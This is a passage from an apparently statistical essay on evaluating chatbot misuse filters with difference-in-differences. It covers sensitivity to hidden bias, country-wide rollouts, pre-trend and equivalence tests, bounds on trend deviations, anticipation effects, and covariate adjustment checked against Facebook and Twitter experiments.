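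The changepoint also depends on the data structure: equally lopsided results give a lower changepoint with quadruples than with followed accounts. A reported Γ is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also states the design and the test.

### The rule that Γ should exceed 2

Some researchers treat a Γ above 2 as strong evidence that a result is robust. *Selection on Unobservables*, an online textbook chapter, calls this a rule of thumb in the literature and credits it to *Online Reputation Management*, a 2017 article about hotel reviews.

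In that article, Proserpio and Zervas asked whether hotels improve their reputation by replying to reviews. They compared TripAdvisor, where hotels regularly reply, with Expedia, where they almost never do. Hotels that replied gained 0.12 stars in their ratings and 12% more reviews. The design resembles difference-in-differences, with Expedia as the control.

The hotel study also has a problem common to many safeguard studies. Hotels tended to start replying after their ratings had dropped, so regression to the mean could account for part of the gain. The Expedia comparison removes that part only if the same drop happened there, which it would not have if the cause was a run of unlucky reviews on TripAdvisor alone.

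The textbook lists a Γ of 2 for this study, which equals the threshold, and gives no argument for setting the threshold at 2. Most of the other marketing studies on its list have values below 2, though the range runs from 1.5 (the effect of sharing advertising revenue on the popularity of content) to 27 (the effect of suspending a paywall on later subscriptions). According to Rosenbaum, a study that linked coffee to heart attacks is sensitive to a bias of only 1.3.

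The threshold has no general basis, because the strength of a plausible confounder depends on the subject. For coursework, even a Γ of 2 might not be enough, because being a student could be a strong enough confounder to explain the result. For malware requests, it may be hard to think of any hidden trait that would account for a Γ of 1.4.

The rule is also much stricter for difference-in-differences than for an ordinary matched comparison. With unlimited data, a matched comparison has a changepoint above 2 if more than 67% of discordant pairs favour a reduction, but difference-in-differences requires more than 80% of informative quadruples to do so. To exceed 80%, a filter would have to prevent over three quarters of misuse, so the rule would reject a filter that halved misuse even if there were no hidden confounder.

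### When a whole tier or country changes at once

The calculations so far treat every quadruple as independent evidence. That may be reasonable if users choose their own plans for unrelated reasons. But if a company switches on a filter for a whole country, it makes one decision for everyone there, and those users also share local shocks. Members of a subscription tier can also share shocks, such as a price rise.

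Hansen and colleagues studied this problem using the 1998 floods in Bangladesh, which hit some villages and spared others. They matched 27 flooded villages to 27 dry ones and compared how many days children had been sick in the two weeks after the flood. The data covered 291 children, but they analyzed 27 pairs of villages because the flood struck whole villages. Children in flooded villages had an estimated 1.04 more sick days. The one-sided p-value was 0.0064 at Γ = 1 and remained below 0.05 at Γ = 1.5. The range of possible estimates included zero only once Γ reached about 4.1.

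Treating the children as independent would cause two errors in opposite directions. It would exaggerate the sample size, which would make the p-value too small. It would also exaggerate how much a hidden bias of a given Γ could distort the result, because it would allow exposure to depend on each child's own characteristics. A flood may hit a village where many children are already sickly, but it hits the whole village, not just the sickliest child.

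This limit on the bias can increase the design sensitivity. In one of Hansen and colleagues' examples, where the effect is half a standard deviation and a quarter of the variation in outcomes lies between groups, the design sensitivity is about 3.5 with one person per group and 7.5 with five. Assigning treatment by group reduces statistical power in a randomized experiment, but in an observational study with many groups it can make the conclusion more robust to bias.

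An analysis that ignores the groups is cautious when there are many varied groups and Γ is well above 1, but it overstates the evidence when there are few groups, Γ is close to 1, or everyone in a group responds alike. Hansen and colleagues show that, for groups with n matched pairs each, multiplying the significance threshold by √n prevents this overstatement. With 100 account pairs per group, a result must be 16.45 standard deviations above the worst-case mean instead of 1.645.

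A safeguard change in a single country usually has the features that make the account-level analysis overstate the evidence. Suppose the filter goes live in Country A but not in Country B, and has no effect. Misuse in A falls by a third when the school year ends there in April, while misuse in B stays the same. The platform finds 10,000 informative quadruples, of which 60% favour a reduction. The account-level p-value at Γ = 1 is practically zero, and the changepoint is 1.20.

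Everyone in A received the filter and nobody in B did, so anything peculiar to A predicts treatment perfectly. It would therefore be misleading to report that a hidden confounder must change the odds of treatment by 20% to explain this result. In amplification terms, Λ has no limit, and Δ only has to be as large as Γ. A confounder could explain the result by raising A's odds of misuse by about 20% in March, relative to B's, and lowering them by the same factor in May, and the end of the school year changes the odds by slightly more than that.

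Counting countries instead of accounts leads to a very different conclusion. If a coin toss had decided which country received the filter, a useless filter would have gone to the country with the larger fall half the time, so the one-sided p-value cannot be lower than 0.5, even with a billion accounts. The same reasoning applies to Keele and colleagues' study of election-day registration, which has 938 quadruples but only one pair of states, Wisconsin and Illinois.

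More countries would help considerably. Suppose the platform matches S treated countries to S control countries and follows them all through both periods. If misuse falls further in the treated country in every pair, the worst-case p-value is

(Γ ÷ (1 + Γ))^S.

Five pairs give a p-value of 0.031 at Γ = 1 and a changepoint of 1.22, and ten pairs give a changepoint of 2.86. Ten pairs of countries can therefore provide stronger evidence than millions of accounts in two countries, but the pairs must be independent. If the company switched on the filter in ten countries because of one European law, the ten pairs may be closer to one independent case than to ten.

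Cluster-robust standard errors, the usual correction for clustered data, do not reliably make up for a shortage of groups. *Pitfalls when estimating treatment effects using clustered data* warns that they can be much too small when few groups are treated or few are controls, even if the total number of groups is large. The warning covers difference-in-differences.

Another advantage of group-wide rollouts is that the estimate includes any influence users in a group have on one another. If people in a country share tricks for evading the filter, that sharing is part of the effect of switching it on there. The estimate then describes a national rollout and might not apply to a filter that reached only a few scattered accounts.

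Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, found that individual-level analyses can also understate robustness in regression. The paper's measure, the robustness value, is the share of the unexplained variation in both the treatment and the outcome that a hidden confounder would have to account for to reduce the estimate to zero. When whole groups receive a treatment, only differences between groups can cause confounding, but the usual calculation also counts variation within groups.

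Strezhnev's correction uses η², the share of the unexplained variation in the outcome that lies between groups. In a study of whether people support climate measures more in counties exposed to rising seas, η² was 0.32, and the correction raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%. The correction could be larger for misuse, since users in the same country differ enormously. But it cannot help a comparison of two countries, because the treatment accounts for the entire difference between them, which leaves no unexplained variation between countries and makes η² zero.

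*Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (Huang, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) develops a sensitivity analysis for studies that weight individuals and groups instead of matching them. The paper uses it to study whether hospitals with a nursing certificate have better results in emergency surgery.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The standard bound allows the hidden confounder both to reach full strength in every matched set and to correlate perfectly with the outcome. Few real traits correlate this closely with an outcome. For example, not every student cheats, and some people who ask a chatbot for essays are not students. Several newer methods therefore make less extreme assumptions.

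One approach limits the average bias instead of the largest. The analyst then has to argue that the average is low, which may be easier than ruling out a few extreme cases. Hasegawa and Small showed in 2017 that the analysis of matched pairs can describe average bias, and Fogarty and Hasegawa later limited the typical and the largest bias together, as recounted in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026).

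*Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies*, by Wu and Li, instead examines how many matched sets would need a large bias. Their example compares blood cadmium in 512 sets, each with one smoker and two non-smokers. To explain the difference between smokers and non-smokers, at least one set would need a bias above 82, at least 10% of sets a bias above 72, and at least 70% a bias above 11. These statements hold together at the 95% confidence level, so the analyst doesn't have to correct for making several of them. The method produces this list without extra assumptions, but the analyst needs outside knowledge to judge how many sets could plausibly be so biased.

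Suppose organized groups control some of a platform's accounts, and hidden bias is unlimited in 20 of the 400 informative quadruples. In the worst case, all 20 favour a reduction whatever the filter does. If 300 quadruples are favourable in total, then 280 of the remaining 380 are favourable, and the changepoint for those 380 is 1.52, slightly below the original 1.58. If the other quadruples had no hidden bias, about 175 of the 400 could have unlimited bias before the result lost significance. With 240 favourable quadruples instead of 300, that number falls to about 49.

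These figures assume that Wu and Li's method carries over to quadruples with Γ² in place of Γ. It probably does for yes-or-no outcomes, since each informative quadruple acts as a single coin flip. However, there appears to be no published extension of the method to difference-in-differences.

Stochastic sensitivity analysis, developed by Lin and colleagues, assumes a weaker link between the confounder and the outcome than the standard calculation does. In the smoking study, the standard calculation in effect assumes that, in the 122 discordant pairs, everyone who died of lung cancer carried a genetic variant that encourages smoking and no surviving partner did. Actual variants are associated with differences of only around 30% in the odds of lung cancer. Lin and colleagues therefore add a number, g, and require each person's chance of having the hidden trait, given the outcomes, to lie between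 g and 1 − g.

With g = 0.1, the worst case gives the person who died a 90% chance of having the trait and the partner a 10% chance. Only the person who died has it in 81% of pairs, only the partner has it in 1%, and the two are alike in the other 18%, where the trait favours neither. The worst-case chance that the smoker is the one who died is then

0.81 × Γ/(1 + Γ) + 0.01 × 1/(1 + Γ) + 0.18 × 1/2.

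At Γ = 14.5 this is about 0.85, the value the standard method reaches at Γ = 5.6, so the changepoint rises from 5.6 to 14.5. The data don't record the trait, so the analyst has to justify the choice of g = 0.1 with other evidence.

The formula should apply directly to pairs of accounts followed over time. With g = 0.1, the changepoint would rise from 2.48 to about 3.3 if 300 of 400 contrasts were favourable, but only from 1.27 to about 1.35 if 240 were. Using separate samples before and after the change would require a new derivation, because each quadruple would contain four people whose hidden traits could combine in more ways. Lin and colleagues do not appear to provide this derivation.

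*Tilted sensitivity analysis in matched observational studies*, by Fogarty, changes the test but keeps the standard model of bias. When a treated unit's score is above the average for its matched set, tilting divides the excess by Γ. The worst case then has a simple formula, even with several controls per treated unit. Tilting often, but not always, raises the design sensitivity, and an analyst can combine the tilted and standard tests to get the higher of their two design sensitivities.

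For matched pairs, tilting gives the same answer as the standard method. It would probably add nothing for quadruples either, because the difference-in-differences analysis reduces them to the same kind of calculation. Tilting might help a platform that matches several control accounts to each treated one, but no one appears to have extended it to difference-in-differences.

The methods of Wu and Li and of Lin and colleagues also assume that treatment assignments in different matched sets are independent, which is false when a company changes the safeguard for a whole country at once. Applying these methods to the accounts in Countries A and B could make the useless filter's apparent effect look more robust, even though the school holiday would be just as likely to have caused it.

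## What usage trends before the change can show

In the example of Countries A and B, the end of the school year caused the fall in misuse, not the filter, but the account-level Γ did not reveal this. Records from the previous April could have revealed it, because misuse would have fallen further in A than in B that month too, without any filter. Analysts use data from the period before a safeguard change, called the pre-period, to judge whether the parallel trends assumption is believable.

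The usual tool is an event-study plot. For each week t, the analyst takes the gap between the two groups' misuse rates and subtracts the gap in a reference week, normally the last one before the change:

βₜ = (free rate − paid rate in week t) − (free rate − paid rate in the reference week).

The plot shows every βₜ with its confidence interval. If the groups moved together before the change, the early points lie near zero. A pre-trend test checks whether any of them differs significantly from zero.

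Single weeks are very noisy when misuse is rare. With a million free and 200,000 paid accounts, the invented platform records about 1,200 and 120 violations a week. If violations are independent, the gap has to move by about 1.8 per 10,000 account-weeks between two weeks before the movement is significant. Four-week blocks reduce this to about 0.9. (Matching would leave fewer accounts and therefore more noise.)

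| Invented example | Free | Paid | Gap | Gap relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 weeks before | 11.6 | 6.0 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| 9–12 weeks before | 12.5 | 6.1 | 6.4 | +0.4 |
| 5–8 weeks before | 11.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | −0.1 |
| 1–4 weeks before (reference) | 12.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| First 4 weeks after | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 |

None of the early blocks is 0.9 away from the reference, so the platform passes the test.

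Every other point is measured against the reference period. If the company tightened the filter after an unusually bad month and the analyst uses that month as the reference, all the other points will be below zero, both before and after the change. The confidence intervals also have to allow for the same accounts appearing week after week. Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, treats a correlation of 0.5 between one period's errors and the next as typical of weekly platform data. In simulations with 500 users, this correlation reduced the chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from 92% to 76%.

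A company that releases a filter country by country needs to read the plot with extra care. Roth (2024) warns that several newer methods for staggered releases calculate the points before the change differently from those after it. Their plots can show a jump or kink at the release date even where the older method shows a straight line.

Researchers often check trends informally. *Nothing to See Here?* (Bilinski and Hatfield, 2018) reviewed 51 difference-in-differences papers in two leading medical journals. About half plotted the two groups and concluded that the lines looked parallel. Another 35% tested for a difference in slope and took a p-value above 0.05 to mean there was none.

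### Total usage and misuse

A company may be able to show that total requests from free accounts and from paid accounts rose and fell together for a year, but this is much weaker evidence than parallel trends in misuse would be. If each free account sends 20 requests a week, 10,000 account-weeks contain 200,000 requests, and only 12 of them are violations. If misuse doubled, total requests would rise by only 0.006%.

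Ordinary use and misuse also have different causes. Working days and holidays drive most requests, while a new jailbreak can increase misuse without affecting ordinary use. Similarly, Australia was a good control for the content of Change.org petitions but not for the number of people writing them.

Total usage is more helpful as a warning than as reassurance. If free accounts' requests surge relative to paid accounts' before the change, new kinds of users have probably arrived, and their misuse may not follow the old pattern. But smooth, parallel lines for total usage mostly reflect the large number of requests. If weekly misuse is too noisy to plot, plotting misuse over longer blocks of time is better than plotting total usage.

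### What a flat pre-trend can hide

Trends that were parallel may not stay parallel. Roth and colleagues repeat Kahn-Lang and Lang's example of boys' and girls' average heights, which rise together until about age 13 and then diverge. It would be wrong to conclude that bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13, make them taller. A filter introduced in mid-June raises the same problem. Misuse by free and paid users may have moved together from February to May because term lasted throughout, so those months are weak evidence of how it would move after term ends. The same weeks of the previous year would be more informative, unless the product or its users have changed too much since.

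The test can also miss trends that were never parallel. Suppose the filter does nothing, but the gap between free and paid accounts narrows by 0.9 in every four-week block. With only one block before the reference, the test detects this drift about half the time. The drift continues at the same rate after the change, so the analyst also falsely finds a significant effect about half the time, ten times as often as a 5% test should. Having three earlier blocks makes a steady drift easier to detect because it adds up over them. Even then, the test misses a drift of 0.27 per block half the time, and by the fourth block after the change that drift produces a false reduction of about 1.1.

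Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* examined 12 published economics papers that had suitable data. None discussed how large a difference in trends their data could rule out. For each paper, Roth calculated how large a steady drift the usual test would catch half the time. In the worst case, this drift would have caused a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and the 95% confidence interval would have contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

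In Ghose Chowdhury's simulations with 1,000 units, the test detected a divergence of 0.05 standard deviations per period 63% of the time. When the divergence was 0.10 and the treatment had no effect, 72% of all simulated studies found a significant effect, as did 25% of those that passed the test. False positives were therefore less common among studies that passed, but still five times as common as they should have been.

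Those figures work better for common outcomes than for misuse. If violations are independent, the weekly count for a free account has a standard deviation of about 0.035. A twentieth of that is 17 violations per 10,000 account-weeks, more than the platform's entire misuse rate. A test on 1,000 accounts would have almost no chance of detecting a realistic drift.

Keeping only the studies that pass can make the bias worse. Roth gives a formula for the average estimate among them:

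true effect + bias from the trend + k × (average measured pre-trend among passing studies − true pre-trend).

The factor k measures how strongly errors before and after the change are correlated. It is 0.5 if all blocks are equally noisy and their errors are independent, because the points share only the reference block. In the example of the useless filter with a drift of 0.9, now with one earlier block, the true pre-trend is +0.9 because the gap was wider in that block. Among the half of studies that pass, the measured pre-trend averages about 0.53. The extra bias is 0.5 × (0.53 − 0.90) = −0.18, so the false reduction grows from 0.90 to 1.08.

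This happens because passing partly depends on chance in the reference block. If the measured gap there is too wide by chance, it hides the earlier narrowing and makes the later narrowing look larger than it is. Roth proves that screening worsens the bias whenever the groups drift steadily apart or together and all blocks are equally noisy. With drifts that the tests would catch half the time, screening increased the bias in the first period after treatment in nine of the 12 papers, doubling it in one, and reduced it in the other three.

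A regulator might still want to accept only evaluations with a flat pre-trend, because the rule also removes some bad studies. But it works badly when most designs are poor or the test has little power. Suppose half of all evaluations have the drift of 0.9 and the others have none. Then 50% of the drifting evaluations and 95% of the sound ones pass the test, and screening lowers the average bias from 0.45 to 0.37. If 95% of evaluations drift, the same rule raises the average bias from 0.86 to 0.98.

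Bilinski and Hatfield measure the effect against the average of the whole pre-period, so the estimate doesn't depend on one reference block. They show that screening with their test then adds no bias if errors are independent. But more drift accumulates between the older blocks and the post-change period, so the original bias is larger. In the example, it would be 1.35 instead of 0.90.

### Putting the burden of proof on the analyst

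The ordinary test assumes that trends were parallel until the data show otherwise, so an analyst with few data nearly always passes. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. Dette and Schumann (2023), in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*, set a threshold U and test

H₀: the largest pre-period deviation is at least U

against the alternative that it is smaller. Rejecting H₀ is positive evidence that any difference in trends was small. Dette and Schumann also offer versions for the average deviation and for its root mean square. The average is risky if the gap moved both ways, because deviations of +2 and −2 cancel.

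On the invented platform, the largest deviation from the reference is 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.46. At the 5% level, the analyst can rule out deviations above roughly 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.46 = 1.2. If nobody set a threshold beforehand, Dette and Schumann suggest reporting this bound, the smallest the data support, and comparing it with the estimated effect. Here it is less than a third of the estimated reduction of 4, which is fairly reassuring. With the same deviations but a tenth of the accounts, the analyst could rule out only deviations above about 2.8, although the data would still pass the ordinary test.

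Very large platforms have the reverse problem. With enough accounts, the ordinary test will flag a deviation of 0.1, even though it could explain almost none of the reduction. An equivalence test becomes more likely to pass as data accumulate, as long as the true deviation is below the threshold.

The threshold is easier to choose when it is expressed as a change in the estimated effect. For a study of T equally spaced periods, Bilinski and Hatfield show that allowing for a steady difference in slope θ changes the estimated effect by T/2 × θ. With four blocks before the change and four after, a slope of −0.1 per block contributes 8/2 × (−0.1) = −0.4 to the estimate. The analyst could decide in advance to tolerate any slope that shifts the estimate by less than 1. If the only concern is exaggerating the filter's benefit, a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, is enough.

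Roth and colleagues consider these tests an improvement, but note that passing one doesn't make the confidence interval for the effect valid. An analyst whose data fail a test also gets no guidance from it on what to do next.

### Differences or proportions

Parallel trends can hold on one scale and fail on another. On the invented platform, the filter's effect is −4 if free misuse would otherwise have fallen by the same amount as paid misuse (to 11), and −3 if it would have fallen by the same proportion (to 10). The two estimates differ by

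starting gap × proportional change among controls = 6 × 1/6 = 1.

Even a wide starting gap therefore matters little if the control group's misuse barely changes.

An analyst can ignore the choice of scale if parallel trends holds for every rescaling of the outcome. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that this happens in essentially three situations: treatment is as good as random, the distribution of untreated outcomes in each group stays the same over time, or the population is a mixture of people for whom one or the other is true. Free and paid accounts probably fit none of these.

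Their result is easy to misapply when analysts record only whether each account misused the system. With a yes-or-no outcome, parallel trends on one scale implies parallel trends on every other, because rescaling only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers. This applies to rescaling each account's outcome. Taking logarithms of a group's misuse rate is a different operation, so analysts must still choose between −4 and −3.

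Roth and Sant'Anna also offer a test that can detect sensitivity to scale. It adds the change in the control group's distribution of outcomes to the treated group's starting distribution and checks whether any share becomes negative. Suppose the filter goes to paid accounts, and 0.15% of them had exactly one violation in the month before. If the share among free accounts fell from 0.30% to 0.10%, the implied share among paid accounts is −0.05%, which is impossible, so parallel trends cannot hold on every scale. In a study of American minimum wages, the test detected sensitivity to scale when the comparison began in 2007 but not when it began in 2010.

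If misuse was flat before the change, the data fit both an additive and a proportional scale. If misuse stayed near 12 among free users and near 6 among paid users for months, both the gap and the ratio were constant. To tell which scale is right, the analyst needs an earlier period in which misuse rose or fell in both groups, such as the previous summer. If misuse fell from 12 to 8 among free users and from 6 to 4 among paid users that summer, the ratio stayed at 2 while the gap shrank from 6 to 4, so the proportional scale fits and the additive one does not.

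The likely causes of a trend also help the analyst choose between an additive and a proportional scale. Holidays that lead everyone to use the chatbot a third less should reduce misuse proportionally, while a bug that flags one harmless request per thousand accounts adds the same amount to both groups. The analyst should choose the scale using these causes and older data, record the choice before looking at the post-change misuse figures, and report results on both scales. Otherwise the analyst could easily settle on −4 because it looks better. Reporting an additive estimate of −4 with a Γ from the test for yes-or-no outcomes would also be inconsistent, because that test assumes something close to proportional trends.

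### Bounding the bias with past deviations

Instead of deciding whether trends were parallel enough, an analyst can ask how much worse the deviation after the change would have to be than anything seen before it. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed a method for this. On the invented platform it has four steps:

1. Calculate how much the gap changed between neighbouring blocks in the pre-period. The gaps of 5.6, 6.4, 5.9 and 6.0 give changes of +0.8, −0.5 and +0.1.
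2. Take the largest, ignoring its sign, which is 0.8.
3. Assume that the trends' deviation in the first block after the change is at most M times as large, or 0.8M.
4. Add and subtract this from the estimate, so the true effect lies between −4 − 0.8M and −4 + 0.8M.

| M | Range for the filter's effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4 |
| 1 | −4.8 to −3.2 |
| 2 | −5.6 to −2.4 |
| 5 | −8 to 0 |

The breakdown value is the M at which the conclusion fails, which is 5 here. The filter's apparent effect could be zero only if the groups diverged at least five times as much after the change as in any earlier block.

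This ignores sampling error, which affects both the estimate and the past deviations. A crude correction uses the unfavourable ends of the two 95% confidence intervals, about −3.2 for the effect and 1.7 for the largest deviation, and reduces the breakdown value to about 1.9. Rambachan and Roth's software, *HonestDiD*, accounts for both errors together. Its documentation gives an example from the expansion of public health insurance in American states. The 95% interval for the increase in coverage is 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points with M = 1 and −0.1 to 8.8 with M = 2, so the breakdown value is about 2.

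Noisy data make the range wider, whereas they make an ordinary pre-trend test easier to pass. That is a considerable advantage for rare misuse.

The range also widens with time, because a new deviation can occur in each block. In block h after the change, the limit is h × 0.8M. If the estimate were still −4 in the fifth block, the breakdown value would be only 1, even before allowing for sampling error. *An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, found this pattern in a study of a French tax cut for restaurants. The rise in profits in the first year was robust, but the estimate for four years later was less so.

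If the gap had been narrowing steadily, it would make more sense to assume that the narrowing continued. Rambachan and Roth therefore offer a second restriction, which limits how much the slope can change from one block to the next. If the gap had been narrowing by 0.5 per block and continued at that rate, −0.5 of the −4 would be due to the old trend and −3.5 to the filter. If the slope could change by up to 0.3, the filter's effect would be between −3.8 and −3.2.

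Γ limits how strongly a hidden confounder could influence which of two matched accounts was treated, and Keele and colleagues calculate it without using pre-trends. M limits how far the groups' average trends could diverge, whatever the cause. A Γ of 1.5 is therefore not comparable to an M of 1.5, and converting one into the other requires further assumptions.

M has a natural benchmark, since M = 1 means that deviations after the change were no larger than the largest one before it. Bounding deviations this way also suits changes that affect a whole country, because it directly limits how far the countries' averages can diverge, including through shared shocks. But the benchmark depends on the pre-period having contained the kind of shock that could follow the change. Suppose the pre-period falls entirely within term, and term then ends after the change, lowering free misuse by 3 and paid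 misuse by 1. The deviation is 2, which is 2.5 times the largest past deviation, so M would have to be at least 2.5 to allow for it. An analyst who considered only values up to 1 would not account for it. If the pre-period had included an earlier end of term, the largest past deviation would have been about 2, and M = 1 would have been enough.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw (*In Defense of the Pre-Test*, 2025) object to extrapolating from earlier trends that were badly mismatched. In their method, the analyst sets an acceptable deviation in advance and tests whether the pre-period stayed below it. The analyst assumes that the later deviation was no worse than the earlier ones only if the pre-period passes this test. Unlike conventional confidence intervals, theirs remain valid in large samples after this screening. They illustrate the method with a reform of local government in Vietnam. Two outcomes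 passed, but the earlier trends for the presence of agricultural centres differed so much that they did not report an effect.

This rule seems sensible for safeguards. If the gap between free and paid misuse had swung by 5 from month to month, a range of −4 ± 5 would be correct but too wide to show whether the safeguard reduced misuse, and the analyst should look for a better control group.

### When users hear about the change early

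If a company announces a filter in advance, users may react before it starts, either by rushing to submit forbidden requests or by leaving early. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, writes the true effect as

ATT = DiD + φ − δ,

where φ is the effect of the announcement on treated accounts in the last period before the change, and δ is the deviation from parallel trends after it. A rush that adds 1 to the free rate before the change makes φ = +1. With no deviation in trends, the true effect is then −4 + 1 = −3, so the rush made the filter look better than it was. If early departures had lowered the rate by 1, the true effect would be −5.

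The event-study plot cannot distinguish a rush from a difference in trends. Suppose there are only two blocks before the change, and the gap rises from 5.2 to 6.0 after the announcement. The rise of 0.8 could be all rush, all trend or a mixture, and a large rush could even be hiding a trend in the other direction. If the rush accounts for an amount a, the trend accounts for 0.8 − a, and Fenaroli applies the limit M to that remainder:

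−4 + a − M|0.8 − a| ≤ ATT ≤ −4 + a + M|0.8 − a|.

The analyst chooses a plausible range for a, calculates both limits at each end of the range, and keeps the lowest and the highest.

| Assumed rush, a | Range of ATT with M = 1 | Range of ATT with M = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.8 to −3.2 | −5.6 to −2.4 |
| 0 to 2 | −4.8 to −0.8 | −5.6 to +0.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | −3.8 to −3.2 | −4.1 to −2.9 |

Allowing for a rush of up to 2 weakens the conclusion considerably, and with M = 2, the filter may have had no effect. But if we are confident that the rush was between 0.5 and 0.8, the range is narrower than if we assume there was no rush, because a difference in trends then has to account for less of the earlier rise.

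Fenaroli applies the method to Medicare Part D, which began covering prescription drugs for older Americans about two years after it was announced. Some people seem to have put off buying drugs until coverage began, which lowered spending beforehand and exaggerated the later increase. Allowing for this delay made the estimated increase less robust, but it still held when the analysis allowed for deviations in trends as large as the largest before the reform.

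A platform can narrow the range for *a* by looking at misuse between the announcement and the change. If daily logs show free misuse jumping within hours of the announcement while paid misuse stays level, a rush is a more likely explanation than a gradual trend. The analyst can also move the reference period to before the announcement. In the example, this gives 2.0 − 5.2 = −3.2 and removes the rush from the estimate, but the parallel trends assumption then has to hold for longer.

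None of this works if the control group also anticipates the change. Once free accounts have the filter, paid users who expect to get it next may rush to submit forbidden requests. Misuse among paid users would then rise after the change, making the filter look more effective than it was.

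## How much bias logged covariates remove

Trends before a safeguard change can show that two groups were already diverging, but they don't provide a better comparison. Matching on logged covariates is meant to supply one, though it can remove only as much bias as the platform's records allow. Researchers can get some idea of how much that is where a company has randomized a feature. They set the randomized control group aside, estimate the effect from ordinary records, and compare that estimate with the experimental result.

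### What the logs contain

A chatbot company usually knows when somebody opened an account, where they are, how they pay, how many requests they send, and which requests its classifiers flagged. Past flags are the most relevant of these to a study of misuse, because they record the same behaviour as the outcome, but few accounts have any. The average free account on the invented platform commits about 0.03 violations in six months, so at least roughly 97% of them have no flag, and matching on flags cannot distinguish between them.

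Other causes of misuse leave little or no trace in the logs. Logs don't record intent, and a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about drug interactions. Someone who uses two chatbots may take forbidden requests to whichever is more permissive that month, and each company has only its own logs. People also share advice on evading filters in forums and group chats, which a company may notice only when somebody tries it. These causes can change from month to month, so difference-in-differences does not remove them.

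### Sharing links on Facebook

The most encouraging comparison comes from *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017), which examined how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing it in a friend's post. Facebook had randomly hidden such posts for a small percentage of user-link pairs. Users shared the link 0.130% of the time when they saw the post and 0.019% of the time when Facebook hid it, so exposure made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

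Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomized control group with users who had not seen a friend share the link. Friends tend to have similar tastes, so these users were already less interested in the link, and the raw comparison gave an effect of 28.5 times. To correct for this, Eckles and Bakshy used logged covariates to estimate each user's chance of exposure, and compared exposed and unexposed users with similar chances, separately for each website. The experiment had 220 million observations, and the substitute control group had 677 million.

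| Covariates | Estimated effect (times as likely) | Bias removed from the ratio | Bias removed from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | – | – |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 28% | 8% |
| Those plus general activity on Facebook | 20.0 | 39% | 13% |
| Those plus past sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 91% | 71% |
| Those plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 | 97% | 88% |
| Experiment | 6.8 | | |

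Most of the bias reduction came from one covariate, the number of links the user had shared from the same website in the previous six months. Adding it to age and gender, with no other covariates, lowered the estimate to 8.9.

The study's headline bias reductions of 91% and "over 97%" refer to the ratio between the two sharing rates. Difference-in-differences usually uses the difference between rates, and on that scale the same covariates still removed 71% and 88% of the bias, according to the study's published probabilities.

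The improvement came mainly from websites that were already popular. For the least popular fifth of sites, every set of covariates left a similar and significant bias, because hardly anyone had shared links from them before. An analyst studying a new kind of misuse, such as a jailbreak that appeared last week, would have the same problem.

### Advertising on Facebook

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, had even richer data and much worse results. They analyzed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook in the United States. Each had a test group who could see an advertisement and a control group who could not, and in the median experiment 77% of the test group saw it. They set the control group aside and compared the people in the test group who saw the advertisement with those who didn't.

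The study adjusted for over 5,000 covariates, including age, interests, recent activity, up to a month of past purchases or other outcomes, and Facebook's own prediction of how each user would respond to the advertisement. It used two methods. One was similar to Eckles and Bakshy's, and the other was double machine learning, which uses flexible models to predict both who sees an advertisement and who acts on it. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which advertising increased each kind of action.

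| Action | Experiments | Double machine learning | Matching on the chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method gave a median lift almost three times too high for early actions and almost five times too high for late ones.

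Gordon and colleagues consider this "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem.'" Facebook auctions each chance to show someone an advertisement, and the winner depends on rival bids and on predictions that Facebook keeps updating. It does not normally store these details for later analysis. Many of the covariates dated from the Sunday before the campaign. Someone who starts shopping for a tent on the tenth day of the campaign becomes more likely both to see a tent advertisement and to buy a tent, but data from before the campaign would not show that they had started shopping.

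The estimates were closer to the truth when more of the test group had not seen the advertisement, which gave the methods more people to choose controls from. A filter that reaches nearly every account would leave few good matches.

### Settings on Twitter

*Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) examined four Twitter features that users could switch off: personalized push notifications, personalized emails, the algorithmic timeline, and a filter that hid low-quality notifications. Twitter had run an experiment on each. The control group never received the feature. The treatment group had it by default, and between 1% and 10% of them opted out. Milli and colleagues ignored the control group and compared users who kept each feature with users who opted out.

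In the experiments, the first three features increased the time people spent on Twitter or on their timeline. The observational estimates showed a decrease for all three, whether the researchers used matching, weighting, regression or no adjustment. This may be because heavy users are more likely to change their settings, or because the people who opted out preferred Twitter without the feature and so used Twitter more once the feature was gone.

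The notification filter is the closest of the four to a safeguard. The outcome was how often users blocked strangers who mentioned them. The observational estimates correctly showed a reduction but overstated it by a factor of 2.5 to 5. A company that evaluated an optional safety filter this way could greatly exaggerate its benefit.

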